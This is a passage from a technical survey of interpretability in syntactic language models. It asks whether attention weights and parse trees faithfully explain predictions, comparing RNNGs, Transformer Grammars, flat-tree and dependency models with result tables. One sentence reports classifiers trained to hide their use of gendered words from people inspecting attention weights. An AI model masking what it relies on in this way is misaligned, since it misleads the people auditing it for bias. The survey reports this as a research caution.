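Researchers have debated whether attention weights explain predictions, mostly in text classification, where a network typically turns each word into a vector and takes a weighted average of the vectors. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the words with the largest weights mattered most. They ranked the words by how sensitive the output was to each one and compared this ranking with the ranking by weight. On film reviews, the correlation was about 0.37 when a bidirectional LSTM had produced the word vectors, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

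Jain and Wallace also changed only the weights that trained networks placed on words. One network classified a review as negative with its weight concentrated on "waste", but another set of weights, concentrated on "was", gave the same output. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. In some tasks, such as detecting diabetes from medical records, a few words were decisive, and moving the weight away from them did change the prediction.

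In reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argued in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with the rest, so weights set by hand do not belong to any trained model. They added that one set of weights can be an explanation without being the only one. Instead of setting weights by hand, they trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions with different weights. This was possible on several tasks, but the new weights seemed to contain less information. On film reviews, a simple network without context reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with the second network's weights.

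Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained networks with the attention weights kept equal. On one set of news articles, this lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they concluded that attention cannot explain much where a network barely needs it. They argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that the existence of alternative weights should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account. They did not claim that attention is faithful in general.

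Later work has mostly remained cautious about treating attention weights as explanations. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) review experiments in which Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers to keep attention away from gendered words while still using them. People who inspected the weights therefore thought the classifiers were unbiased. Bibal and colleagues also report that altering the weights harms performance more in tasks that involve two texts, such as translation, and they consider how to measure faithfulness an open question. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude that attention weights are useful for forming hypotheses, but that only an intervention can establish which parts of a network produce its behaviour.

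Part of the case against attention applies less to the gated-attention RNNG. Jain and Wallace suspected that the bidirectional LSTM caused the trouble, because it mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector. When they used a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. In the noun phrase "the final hour", the RNNG also applies its weights to a separate vector for each of the three words, so the weight on "hour" at least refers to that word.

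Kuncoro and colleagues did not intervene on the weights to test whether they affect the model's prediction of the next word. Researchers could retrain the model with equal weights and check whether its perplexity rises above 100.9. They could also shift the weight from the object of "handle" to the verb in the trained model and measure how the probabilities of the following words change. If "at" really supplies 99 per cent of what the parts contribute to the vector for a prepositional phrase, replacing the noun after it should barely affect anything the model generates after the phrase closes.

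## Transformer language models that restrict attention to the parse

In a stack-only RNNG, the words of a finished phrase can affect later predictions only through the phrase vector. Nearly all current large language models are Transformers, which have no stack. A Transformer keeps a vector for every earlier position in the text and can use any of these vectors to predict the next word. To limit it to the paths of a parse, researchers have to control which positions it can use.

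### Attention masks and flat trees

A Transformer processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, position i computes a score s_ij for every position j, and the attention step turns these scores into weights:

weight_ij = A_ij exp(s_ij) / Σ_k A_ik exp(s_ik)

The model uses the weights to average the vectors at the other positions, and the new vector for position i depends on that average. In the attention mask, A_ij is 1 if position i may attend to position j and 0 otherwise. In an ordinary language model, the only zeros are for later positions, which contain the words the model has to predict. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so a mask can completely block a path for information. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, normally all with the same mask.

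The simplest syntactic Transformer keeps the ordinary attention mask and adds the parse to the text as brackets. The model reads and predicts these brackets as extra tokens, so it learns from strings such as "(S (NP the blue bird NP) (VP sings VP) S)". Choe and Charniak had done this with an LSTM. Qian, Naseem and colleagues (2021) tried it with a Transformer in *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models*.

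In such a flat-tree model, the brackets can influence the next word, but the model can also attend to every earlier word. When it predicts "sings", for example, it can attend to "bird" as directly as to "NP)". The architecture therefore doesn't route all information through the brackets, and how much the model relies on them depends on what it learns.

### STACK and COMPOSE attention

*Transformer Grammars* (Sartran, Barrett et al., 2022) changes the attention mask as well as the text. A Transformer Grammar uses two kinds of attention to hide the contents of a phrase as soon as the phrase is finished. In COMPOSE attention, a closing bracket attends only to its own phrase, and the result is a vector that represents the phrase. In STACK attention, a position attends to whatever an RNNG would have on its stack at that point.

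A closing bracket needs both kinds of attention, one to build the phrase vector and one to predict what comes next. Each position can perform only one kind, so the model's input contains every closing bracket twice. The first copy builds the phrase vector and makes no prediction. The table goes through the example. Its third column leaves out each position's own input, which the position can also use.

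| Position and input | Attention | Earlier positions it can attend to | Predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 start symbol | STACK | none | (S |
| 1 (S | STACK | 0 | (NP |
| 2 (NP | STACK | 0, 1 | the |
| 3 the | STACK | 0, 1, 2 | blue |
| 4 blue | STACK | 0, 1, 2, 3 | bird |
| 5 bird | STACK | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | NP) |
| 6 NP) | COMPOSE | 2, 3, 4, 5 | – |
| 7 NP) | STACK | 0, 1, 6 | (VP |
| 8 (VP | STACK | 0, 1, 6 | sings |
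| 9 sings | STACK | 0, 1, 6, 8 | VP) |
| 10 VP) | COMPOSE | 8, 9 | – |
| 11 VP) | STACK | 0, 1, 6, 10 | S) |
| 12 S) | COMPOSE | 1, 6, 10 | – |
| 13 S) | STACK | 0, 12 | – |

Position 6 builds the phrase vector for "the blue bird". Later positions cannot attend to positions 2 to 5. The model predicts "sings" at position 8, which can attend to the start symbol, "(S", the phrase vector and its own symbol, "(VP". Position 9, which contains "sings", can attend to the same four items and to itself, but not to "the", "blue" or "bird". If the subject were "the blue birds", information about the plural could reach the verb only through position 6.

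The trees are known during training, so a program can compute the whole mask beforehand and process all positions in parallel. This made Transformer Grammars much faster to train than even Noji and Oseki's version of the RNNG.

### Outside context and the depth limit

The mask is the same in every layer, but the vectors change from layer to layer, and this lets some outside context into a phrase vector. The word "bird" can reach the vector for the verb phrase in three steps:

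1. In the first layer, position 6 attends to "bird", so the noun phrase's vector can contain it.
2. In the second layer, "sings" attends to position 6 and can pick up the same information.
3. In the third layer, position 10 attends to "sings", so the verb phrase's vector can contain something about the subject.

In an RNNG, the vector for this verb phrase would depend only on the label VP and the word "sings". A Transformer Grammar therefore doesn't strictly satisfy routing. In the gated-attention RNNG, context could also affect a phrase's vector, but only by changing the proportions in which the parts were mixed.

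This leak is much narrower than the RNNG's buffer, because information about "bird" can still leave the noun phrase only through position 6. But it matters for experiments, because if a researcher overwrote the noun phrase's vector after the verb phrase had closed, the verb phrase's vector could still contain traces of the subject.

Sartran and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to make the model use the leak. Training adjusts a phrase vector to improve the later predictions that depend on it, and the model can get context from outside the phrase more directly for those predictions by attending to the other items on the stack. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure how much outside context the vectors contain.

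A Transformer Grammar also has a limit on the depth of composition, since each layer performs only one round. In the first layer, position 12 combines the bare symbols "(S", "NP)" and "VP)", because positions 6 and 10 do not yet contain anything about their words. Information about "bird" can reach position 12 in the second layer at the earliest. A word needs at least as many layers as its depth in the tree to affect the vector at the top. An RNNG has no such limit because it finishes composing each phrase before using the result.

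### What Transformer Grammars gain and lose

Sartran and colleagues compared Transformer Grammars with flat-tree models and plain Transformers of the same size. They trained each type 100 times from different random starting points. The models trained on the Penn Treebank had 12 million parameters, and those trained on a news corpus of about 40 million words had 252 million. The table gives average perplexities, followed by the syntactic generalization score of the models trained on single sentences.

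| Model | Penn Treebank | News, single sentences | News, whole documents | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 62.6 | 31.2 | 23.1 | 69.5 |
| Flat trees | 61.2 | 29.8 | 22.1 | 80.2 |
| Transformer Grammar | 61.8 | 30.3 | 26.3 | 82.5 |

Most of the improvement in grammar came from having trees at all. Hiding finished phrases added 2.3 points, nearly all on tests of words such as "herself" or "ever", which depend on another word in a particular structural position.

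The Transformer Grammar's predictions were only about 0.02 bits per word worse than the flat-tree model's on single sentences, but 0.25 bits worse on documents. Access to the preceding sentences improved the plain and flat-tree models by about 0.43 bits per word, but the Transformer Grammar by only 0.20. A Transformer Grammar keeps a single position for each finished sentence, and Sartran and colleagues conclude that long texts need a form of memory partly independent of syntax.

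They also compared the models word by word on the validation documents, which the models had not trained on, by subtracting the flat-tree model's log probability from the Transformer Grammar's. The average difference was −0.29 for words that had occurred in an earlier sentence but not yet in the current one, −0.10 for words already used in the current sentence, and −0.13 for words new to the document. Relative to the flat-tree model, the Transformer Grammar was worst at predicting words repeated from earlier sentences, such as a name introduced at the start of an article. It showed no special difficulty with words repeated within a sentence.

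The average difference was also furthest below zero for rare words, at −0.55, compared with −0.24 for less common words and −0.05 for the most common. If these are natural logarithms, a rare word typically received less than 60 per cent of the probability that the flat-tree model gave it. Both groupings explain only a few per cent of the variation from word to word, so much of the difference between the models has other causes.

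A test of the vectors supports the same conclusion. Sartran and colleagues trained classifiers to determine from a phrase's vector whether the phrase contained a particular word. This was much easier with the flat-tree model's vectors than with the Transformer Grammar's.

### Sixteen variants with and without the side channel

Unlike a Transformer Grammar, the flat-tree model leaves finished phrases visible and is not forced to build phrase vectors. Zhao and colleagues separated these two differences in 2025 by training eight pairs of models. All sixteen compose phrase vectors, but only one in each pair leaves the contents of finished phrases visible.

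The pairs cover every combination of three other choices. The trees are either binary, with exactly two parts in every phrase, or non-binary. The model generates them either top-down, with opening and closing brackets, or bottom-up, with closing brackets only. Composition is either internal, where the Transformer itself composes phrases as in a Transformer Grammar, or external, where a small separate network composes them and its output becomes an input to the Transformer. All the trees are unlabelled, and the models are about the size of the smallest GPT-2.

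| Trees, order, composition | Perplexity, visible | Perplexity, hidden | Grammar score, visible | Grammar score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, bottom-up, external | 20.51 | 24.15 | 80.1 | 82.4 |
| Binary, bottom-up, internal | 19.99 | 21.32 | 77.5 | 79.7 |
| Binary, top-down, external | 23.62 | 27.21 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| Binary, top-down, internal | 22.02 | 26.50 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| Non-binary, bottom-up, external | 23.85 | 24.07 | 40.8 | 51.8 |
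| Non-binary, bottom-up, internal | 19.36 | 22.01 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| Non-binary, top-down, external | 20.88 | 25.15 | 51.1 | 51.9 |
| Non-binary, top-down, internal | 18.11 | 22.30 | 78.1 | 75.6 |

A plain Transformer had a perplexity of 17.31, compared with 19.97 for a model with flat, non-binary trees. Their grammar scores were 64.1 and 73.1, respectively. The perplexities of the syntactic models are upper bounds, so these figures do not show that trees made prediction worse.

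Hiding finished phrases worsened predictions by 0.01 to 0.30 bits per word. Zhao and colleagues trained one of the models three times, and its grammar scores had a standard deviation of 0.3. Three of the four gains in grammar scores with binary trees are therefore probably too large to be due to chance, but the fourth, a gain of 0.7, is less certain.

The best grammar score, 82.4, is 18 points above the plain Transformer's. About 14 of those points came with the trees, before anything forced the model to use phrase vectors. A flat-tree model with binary trees written bottom-up scored 78.6. Adding external composition raised the score to 80.1, and hiding the finished phrases added the last 2.3 points.

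Restricting attention hurt performance most in summarization. Zhao and colleagues had the better models write one-sentence summaries of news articles and scored their overlap with human summaries from 0 to 100.

| Model | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, bottom-up, external | 20.33 | 16.02 |
| Binary, bottom-up, internal | 20.29 | 17.12 |
| Non-binary, bottom-up, internal | 20.44 | 16.68 |
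| Non-binary, top-down, internal | 20.81 | 18.07 |

The plain Transformer scored 18.82 and the flat-tree model 20.88. All four models with hidden phrases did worse than the plain one, even though they also received parse trees of the article. Hiding phrases gave the design in the first row the best grammar score of all but the worst summaries.

*Does Traversal Order Matter?* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the contrast with three orders of building a tree. The usual order completes each phrase before starting the next. The second goes through the tree level by level, and the third opens all the parts of a phrase before filling in the first. Hiding raised perplexity in all twelve pairs of models. The study tested nine of the pairs further, and in all nine, hiding lowered the summarization score by 2.3 to 3.7 points. It also raised accuracy in all nine on BLiMP, a collection of sentence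 pairs with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence each, but by at most 2.1 points and in one case by only 0.04.

In the largest test so far, *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026), Wang, Tu and colleagues trained Transformer Grammars on BBC news articles, with finished phrases either hidden or visible.

| Parameters | Finished phrases | Perplexity | Grammar score | BLiMP | Summaries |
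|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | visible | 14.66 | 78.6 | 81.8 | 21.9 |
| 100 million | hidden | 16.41 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 20.2 |
| 500 million | visible | 14.00 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 22.1 |
| 500 million | hidden | 15.47 | 79.6 | 83.3 | 20.7 |

Hiding raised perplexity by about 0.15 bits per word at both sizes and again made the summaries worse. The benefit for grammar is no longer clear, because in the larger models hiding raised the agreement score from 70.2 to 84.2 but lowered the score for long-distance dependencies from 79.4 to 70.2. The two sizes were trained on different versions of the corpus, so the table does not establish a trend with size.

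### What the open models use the side channel for

The open models, in which finished phrases stay visible, had lower perplexity than their hidden counterparts, which is good evidence that they use the words in those phrases directly. Hiding the phrases hurts performance most in documents, on rare words, on words repeated from earlier sentences, and in summaries, which depend on names and details from the article. This suggests that the open models use their direct access mainly to keep track of particular words, which a phrase vector preserves poorly.

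If so, much of the information in the side channel passes between sentences, and we wouldn't expect the parse of the current sentence to explain it. Prediction is only 0.02 bits worse on single sentences, which suggests that routing words through phrase vectors does little harm within a sentence. But like the RNNG ablations, that figure comes from comparing separately trained models. It measures how hard it is to replace direct access to words, and a flat-tree model may rely on that access much more than the figure suggests.

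The open models probably use the side channel for grammar as well. With binary trees, hiding the words raised their grammar scores every time, which could not have happened if the models took grammatical information only from phrase vectors. Direct access to words seems to have done some harm there, either because it led the models to rely on the wrong noun or because it weakened the training pressure to build good phrase vectors. In both cases, the tree an open model displays does not fully explain its grammatical predictions.

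Poor composition, at least as the grammar tests measure it, does not predict how many bits the models lose from hiding. With binary trees written bottom-up, the external network gave better grammar scores than internal composition did, yet the models lost 0.24 bits from hiding with the external network and only 0.09 with internal composition. In one of the two designs where composition failed, the loss was almost zero. Some of the composition functions were certainly weak, and the small external network failed with non-binary trees, so a better function might still fit everything useful into a phrase vector and eliminate the loss.

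These comparisons don't rule out that a larger phrase vector would preserve more names and rare words. If it did, that would still support the interpretation that the open models attend to words directly because their phrase vectors lack such details.

The depth limit is not the main cause either. It should do the most harm with binary trees, which are deeper, but among the models with internal composition, hiding did less harm with binary trees than with non-binary ones. Models with external composition have no depth limit, and hiding still did a lot of harm in three of their four pairs.

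Hidden positions may also be useful as working memory, whatever words they contain. Wang and colleagues tested a related idea with plain Transformers by inserting one or two blank "pause" tokens after every word, which gives the model more positions to compute with. This raised summary scores by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Hiding finished phrases lowered the scores by 1.8 points in the smaller models and 1.5 in the larger ones, so the loss of working memory probably explains only part of the drop.

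The perplexities could also mislead if the upper bounds were looser for the hidden models. Zhao and colleagues report that the flat-tree model's perplexity fell from 20.99 with one tree per sentence to 19.97 with 300, a difference of 0.07 bits. Trees beyond the first 300 would probably lower it by less. To account for gaps of 0.2 or 0.3 bits, the bounds would therefore have to be much looser for the hidden models. Looser bounds also could not explain the poor summaries, which do not depend on estimated probabilities.

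### Designs between open and closed

Several other models use the parse to guide attention but leave the side channel open. Besides the plain flat-tree model, Qian and colleagues built a version with two specialised attention heads. One attends to the inside of the most recently opened phrase and the other to everything outside it. The remaining heads use the ordinary mask, so any earlier word can still influence the prediction directly.

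They also tried what they call a structural scaffold, in which the model learns to predict the parse as a separate task. This may improve the vectors it uses to predict words, but if the predicted parse isn't fed back into the model, changing the parse can't change the prediction of the next word. Such a model resembles the LSTM with an independent parser, except that the parser and the language model share a network.

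Wang and colleagues gave half of the heads in each layer the Transformer Grammar's mask and the other half the ordinary one. This design had the lowest perplexity of all their models at both sizes, 14.48 and 13.79. Masking some of the heads can help a model predict, but it does not establish that information is routed through the parse, because a single unrestricted head can pass on information about a word without following the parse.

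Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Pushdown Layers*, don't use a mask for the parse at all. Their model records how deeply each earlier word is nested in the finished phrases so far. After "The dog is", the record is 1, 1, 0, because "The dog" is a phrase and "is" does not yet belong to one. When the model adds "happy" and completes the sentence, the record becomes 2, 2, 2, 2. Each depth has a learned vector, which the model adds to the word's own vector before it computes the attention score:

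score_ij = (h_j + d_ij)ᵀ W_kᵀ W_q h_i

Here h_i and h_j are the vectors at the two positions, d_ij is the vector for the depth of word j at that moment, and W_k and W_q are learned matrices. *GiLT* (2026) points out that this design adds no symbols to the model's vocabulary. The parse can make the model attend less to a finished phrase, but the model can still attend to every word, and no phrase vector replaces the words.

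Pushdown Layers still did about as well on grammar as a Transformer Grammar, scoring 82.3 against 82.5. Murty and colleagues also found that their model needed only a third to a fifth as much training text to match an ordinary Transformer on grammar. A model therefore doesn't need a closed side channel to do well on grammar, and a high score is no evidence that it has one. However, Wang and colleagues' own 100-million-parameter version of Pushdown Layers scored 74.9, compared with 81.4 for their flat-tree model, so the result may depend on details of the implementation.

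### Hiding words behind their heads

A dependency tree links each word to its head, the word it depends on, instead of grouping words into phrases. *Dependency Transformer Grammars* (Zhao, Lou and Tu, 2024) adapts the Transformer Grammar's mask to these trees. When the model links a word to its head, it computes a new vector from the two to represent the head, and hides both originals. Information about a word in the middle of a long subject may therefore pass through several heads before it can affect the verb.

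They compared this model with one that generated the same words and links under the ordinary mask. On single sentences, hiding again raised perplexity only slightly, from 14.4 to 14.9, or about 0.05 bits per word. It raised the syntactic generalization score from 81.1 to 83.9 but lowered accuracy on BLiMP from 77.3 to 76.1.

One of their examples illustrates why. In "The manager to the side of the architects likes to gamble", the open model wrongly gave "like" a higher probability than "likes", apparently because of the plural noun just before the verb. The model with hidden words got this right. When it reaches the verb, it can use "architects" only as part of the vector for "manager".

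The other example is "No actor arrived at at most six lakes", which is unacceptable because "at most" cannot follow a negative subject of this kind. An ordinary Transformer can attend to "No" and lower the probability of "at most". The dependency model has already merged "No" into the vector for "actor", which may not preserve the word's meaning even though the tree shows where it belongs. Zhao, Lou and Tu think this merging is why such sentences are harder for the dependency model.

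In the syntactic generalization tests, the model with hidden words got 69 items right that the open model got wrong, and the reverse was true of 57 items. Its higher score therefore combines many gains with almost as many losses.

### A Transformer with a real stack

*Composition, Attention, or Both?* (Yoshida and Oseki, 2022) introduces the Composition Attention Grammar, the Transformer model closest to the stack-only RNNG. Like an RNNG, it keeps an actual stack and composes each phrase with a bidirectional LSTM. The Transformer attends only to the items on the stack. The composition function receives only the phrase's label and parts, so outside context cannot enter a phrase vector. Composition also has no depth limit. Given a parse, the model therefore satisfies routing by design.

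Yoshida and Oseki trained it alongside six other models, all with about 16.6 million parameters, on the same 42 million tokens of news.

| Network | Words only | Flat trees | Stack and composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 56.6 | 72.5 | 81.1 |
| Transformer | 48.1 | 75.4 | 83.8 |

Composition raised the syntactic generalization scores of both types of network by more than 8 points. The seventh model, a Transformer with two specialised heads like the one by Qian and colleagues, scored only 69.6. Qian and colleagues' model scored 74.8, but it had two specialised heads out of twelve, while Yoshida and Oseki's had two out of four.

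The flat-tree Transformer had the better perplexity, so closing the side channel again improved grammar but worsened prediction. Composition also made the models slightly worse on sentences like "The shirt that the man bought ripped". To prefer this to "The shirt that the man ripped bought", a model needs to retain the information that the subject is a thing rather than a person. The models with composition usually parsed these sentences correctly, so wrong trees do not explain their errors. Yoshida and Oseki suggest that phrase vectors preserve grammatical features such as number better than they preserve meaning, but they did not examine the vectors directly, and the differences were only 2 to 5 points.

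Like an RNNG, the model is slow to train. Even at this small size, training took two weeks on eight graphics processors.

### Flat trees at a billion parameters

Nobody has yet published the comparison between hidden and visible phrases for much larger models. Wang and colleagues scaled up to a billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens of text, but only with the ordinary mask. They dropped the restricted masks because flat trees had produced better summaries and work with faster attention software.

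At this size, their best flat-tree model answered 55.9 per cent of questions correctly on average across eleven sets of tasks, compared with 53.2 for a plain Transformer. But a plain Transformer with two pause tokens after every word reached 55.8. On these tasks, the brackets helped about as much as blank tokens that added a similar amount of computation. An improvement from adding trees is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the structure the trees describe.

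The same flat-tree model still scored slightly higher on syntactic generalization, with 89.0 compared with 88.0 for the plain Transformer and 86.6 for the one with pause tokens. Its 1-point lead over the plain Transformer was much smaller than the 9.7-point lead between the same two types of model at 100 million parameters, though the training text was also different.

Wang and colleagues suggest that flat-tree models may learn to collect information about a phrase at its closing bracket, even though no mask forces them to. The model could then attend to the bracket when it needs a summary and to the words when it needs details. If the models work this way, their parses would explain only part of each prediction. Wang and colleagues did not test this idea, which they note would require intervening on the models' internal representations or attention.

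## Models trained on wrong, trivial or self-taught trees

At a billion parameters, blank tokens helped a plain Transformer about as much as brackets did. Perhaps any tree, then, would help about as much as a correct one. Researchers have tested this by training the same kind of model on correct trees, random trees, and trivial trees that always branch in one direction. They have also trained models that learn their own trees.

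### One network, several sources of trees

Kim and colleagues used a simplified RNNG with only the stack. Its trees have no labels, and every phrase has exactly two parts. The model can only generate a word or combine the top two items on the stack. The table shows its perplexity on the English and Chinese treebanks after training on different trees. The plain LSTM is the same size as the RNNG's stack LSTM.

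| Training trees | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated | 88.7 | 193.1 |
| Right-branching | 93.3 | 203.5 |
| Left-branching | 100.9 | 223.6 |
| Random | 113.2 | 209.1 |
| None (plain LSTM) | 93.2 | 201.3 |

In English, annotated trees improved on the plain LSTM by only about 0.07 bits per word, while random trees made prediction worse by 0.28 bits. Some of that loss may be an artefact of using a sample to estimate a sum over billions of roughly equally likely trees. But random trees should harm a model without a side channel. Once the network has combined two words, it can use only the combined vector, and with random trees it never learns which words will be combined or what information their vector should preserve.

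A left-branching tree for "The hungry cat meows" is (((The hungry) cat) meows). The model combines items as soon as it can, so a single vector always holds everything generated so far. This tree puts the early words through the composition network more times than any other tree would. The model did badly, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the RNNG's advantage does not come simply from the extra depth of computation.

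The right-branching tree is (The (hungry (cat meows))). Its innermost phrase is "cat meows", so the model cannot combine anything until it has generated the last word and has no words left to predict. Until then, the stack holds the separate words in order, and the stack LSTM processes them one by one, exactly as an ordinary LSTM language model would. This is why the two perplexities, 93.3 and 93.2, are almost the same.

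### A tree that carries no information

The right-branching RNNG is a hard case for the definitions of influence and routing. It satisfies routing, because every item on its stack is a single word and the prediction depends only on those items. It probably satisfies influence too. Forcing the model to combine "The" and "hungry" early would almost certainly change the next prediction, if only because the network was never trained to predict a word from such a vector.

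But the tree explains nothing about the model's predictions, because its shape depends only on the number of words in the sentence. Before the model generates "meows", the partial parse contains only the words "The hungry cat" and no finished phrase. Such trees would also reduce Chelba and Jelinek's model to a trigram model.

Requiring sufficiency rules this case out, because all sentences of the same length get the same brackets. A less demanding remedy is to define influence using only parses to which the model gives some weight. The right-branching RNNG gives practically all its weight to one tree per sentence, so there is no other parse to substitute. A model trained on annotated trees usually gives weight to several parses, and a researcher can check whether its predictions differ between them.

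### Trivial trees in a Transformer

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their flat-tree Transformer to find out whether syntactic models do better because of the syntax or because brackets make the text longer and so give the model more computation.

| Trees | Grammar score | Perplexity, one tree | Perplexity, up to 300 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a parser | 73.1 | 20.99 | 19.97 |
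| Right-branching | 42.5 | 21.34 | 21.22 |
| Left-branching | 54.2 | 22.20 | 21.93 |

With one tree per sentence, models trained on real trees did only 0.02 bits per word better than models trained on right-branching trees, but they scored more than 30 points higher on syntactic generalization. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains come from real syntax.

Perplexity and grammar test scores can diverge this much partly because the grammar tests consist of sentences in which the correct answer depends on the structure, and average perplexity hides differences on such sentences.

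Single-tree perplexity measures how well a model predicts the brackets as well as the words. In a right-branching tree, one opening bracket precedes every word except the last, so the brackets are almost entirely predictable except for when the sentence will end. Real brackets are harder to predict, but they make the words easier to predict. A model trained on real trees can therefore predict words much better than one trained on right-branching trees and still have a similar perplexity, because the difficulty of predicting its brackets offsets most of the gain.

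The researchers supply the tree when they measure perplexity, but in the grammar tests the model has to find its own parses by beam search. Zhao and colleagues allowed at most three opening brackets in a row in that search. A left-branching tree opens all its phrases before the first word, so a ten-word sentence needs nine opening brackets in a row. If the same limit applied to the left-branching baseline, the search could not find the only kind of tree the model had learned, and the grammar score of 54.2 would partly reflect the limit. The limit can't explain the even lower score for right-branching trees, which never need two opening brackets in a row.

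The right-branching model's score of 42.5 is also odd because a plain Transformer with no brackets scored 64.1. If right-branching brackets were merely useless, the two models should have scored about the same, so something about the brackets or the search lowered the score. Zhao and colleagues do not explain this. The 9-point lead of real trees over no trees is therefore a better estimate of what the syntax contributed than the 31-point lead over right-branching trees.

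### Shuffled brackets

In a more recent control, Wang and colleagues shuffled the brackets in the text for their 100-million-parameter models but left the words in order. For example, "(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)" might become "(S VP) Cats (VP chase S) mice". The table compares the results with those for correctly placed brackets and for the blank pause tokens described earlier.

| Training text | Syntactic generalization | BLiMP | Summaries |
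|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 69.8 | 70.8 | 22.0 |
| Real brackets | 81.4 | 81.0 | 22.8 |
| Shuffled brackets | 76.6 | 67.8 | 21.6 |
| One pause per word | 75.1 | 70.9 | 22.4 |
| Two pauses per word | 77.0 | 72.6 | 22.3 |

On BLiMP, the improvement depended on the content of the tree. Real brackets added 10 points, two pause tokens added less than 2, and shuffled brackets made the model worse than having no brackets. On syntactic generalization, shuffled brackets produced more than half the improvement of real ones, and two pause tokens did about as well as shuffled brackets. Some of the gains on this test that earlier studies credited to trees may therefore come from having extra positions to compute with.

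Shuffling does not remove all the syntax, since the labels and their number stay the same. A label for a subordinate clause shows that the sentence has one, even if the label is in the wrong place. The result also contrasts with that of Zhao and colleagues, whose trivial trees lowered the syntactic generalization score instead of raising it. The studies use different corpora and brackets, and neither isolates the cause.

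### An RNNG that learns its own trees

Correct trees need not come from linguists, and a model might do better with trees of its own. Kim and colleagues trained an unsupervised version of their RNNG on sentences alone. Since the exact sum over trees is out of reach, the RNNG learns together with a separate parser that proposes trees. For each sentence, training goes as follows:

1. The parser processes the whole sentence and gives every stretch of words a score for being a phrase. The scores determine a probability for every possible binary tree.
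2. The program draws eight trees at random according to those probabilities.
3. The RNNG computes the joint probability of the sentence and each tree.
4. Training adjusts the RNNG to raise these joint probabilities.
5. Training also adjusts the parser to favour the trees that had a higher joint probability than the others. An added reward for entropy discourages it from settling on a single tree.

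Let q(y | x) be the parser's probability for the tree y of the sentence x. On average, these steps increase

log p(x) − KL(q(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

The first term is the log probability of the words, and the second is the divergence between the parser's distribution over trees and the RNNG's. Training can reduce that divergence by changing either network, so the RNNG also adapts to the parser. Kim and colleagues relied on this by using a parser that scores each stretch of words separately. This limits the distributions the parser can represent, which steers the RNNG towards trees with some structure. When they tried a more flexible parser, it eventually produced only left-branching trees. They also stopped training the parser after the first two of 18 passes through the data, so the RNNG adapted to a fixed parser for the remaining 16.

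The unsupervised RNNG had a perplexity of 90.6, compared with 93.2 for the plain LSTM and 88.7 for the RNNG with annotated trees. On a larger corpus of a million sentences, it reached 71.8, compared with 77.4 for the LSTM and 72.9 for an RNNG trained on the output of an accurate parser. But its trees were not much like a linguist's. The table gives their F1 against other trees.

| Compared with | English | Chinese |
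|---|---|---|
| Linguists' trees | 40.7 | 29.1 |
| Right-branching trees | 68.3 | 51.2 |
| Left-branching trees | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Trees from the RNNG trained on annotations | 55.4 | 47.1 |
| A second training run | 92.3 | 87.3 |

Because the linguists' phrases can have more than two parts, the best possible binary trees would score only 82.5 in English. The learned trees still have much more in common with right-branching trees, which score 34.8 against the linguists' trees.

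A shared preference for right-branching trees only partly explains why the two runs agreed. If each run shared 68 per cent of its phrases with the right-branching tree but chose them independently, the overlap from those phrases would be only about 47 per cent. The model also learned the same additional structure in both runs.

### Evidence that the model uses its trees

Comparing a model's ordinary perplexity with its perplexity given a tree, which Kim and colleagues call reconstruction perplexity, can test whether its trees influence its words. The two can differ if the trees have an influence, but they would be equal in the imaginary model that combines a plain LSTM with an independent parser, because its trees do not affect its words.

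| Model | Perplexity | Perplexity given a tree | Difference in bits per word | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, annotated trees | 88.7 | 74.6 | 0.25 | 7.10 |
| English, self-taught trees | 90.6 | 73.4 | 0.30 | 6.13 |
| Chinese, annotated trees | 193.1 | 183.4 | 0.07 | 11.11 |
| Chinese, self-taught trees | 195.7 | 151.9 | 0.37 | 8.91 |

All four models pass. The last column gives the divergence per sentence between the parser's distribution over trees and the RNNG's step-by-step predictions of structure. The divergence would be close to zero if the trees were always right-branching, and it is not, which rules out the hard case above. On its own, it would not rule out the imaginary model, whose parser could also produce varied trees.

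The differences in bits probably overstate how much trees influence ordinary left-to-right prediction. The trees come from a parser that uses the whole sentence, so they can contain hints about later words. For example, if a tree closes a phrase just after "cat", the next word is more likely to be "meows" than "food". Such hints can help only if the RNNG uses the tree, so the trees do still influence its predictions.

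In both languages, the self-taught trees improved word prediction more than the annotated ones did, although they matched linguists' analyses much less closely. This makes sense, because training rewarded the parser for trees that made the words probable. An F1 of 40.7 therefore counts against the plausibility of these trees but not their faithfulness.

Trees with implausible phrases are still harder to interpret. A reader who sees a familiar noun phrase can use their knowledge of English to work out which verbs might follow. An unfamiliar grouping does not help in this way until someone has discovered how the model uses it. Kim and colleagues partly explained the model's groupings by showing that it relied heavily on punctuation to find phrases. When they removed punctuation from the training text, its trees were no better than right-branching ones. Some of its brackets may therefore mark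 little more than the position of a comma, even where they coincide with a clause.

The self-taught trees also improved grammatical accuracy only slightly. On pairs of sentences testing subject-verb agreement, the RNNG trained on annotated trees was right 89.4 per cent of the time, the unsupervised one 67.2 per cent and the plain LSTM 63.5 per cent. The unsupervised model's errors had a similar distribution to the LSTM's. A tree can thus affect word prediction considerably without making the model good at grammar.

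### Trees extracted from gates

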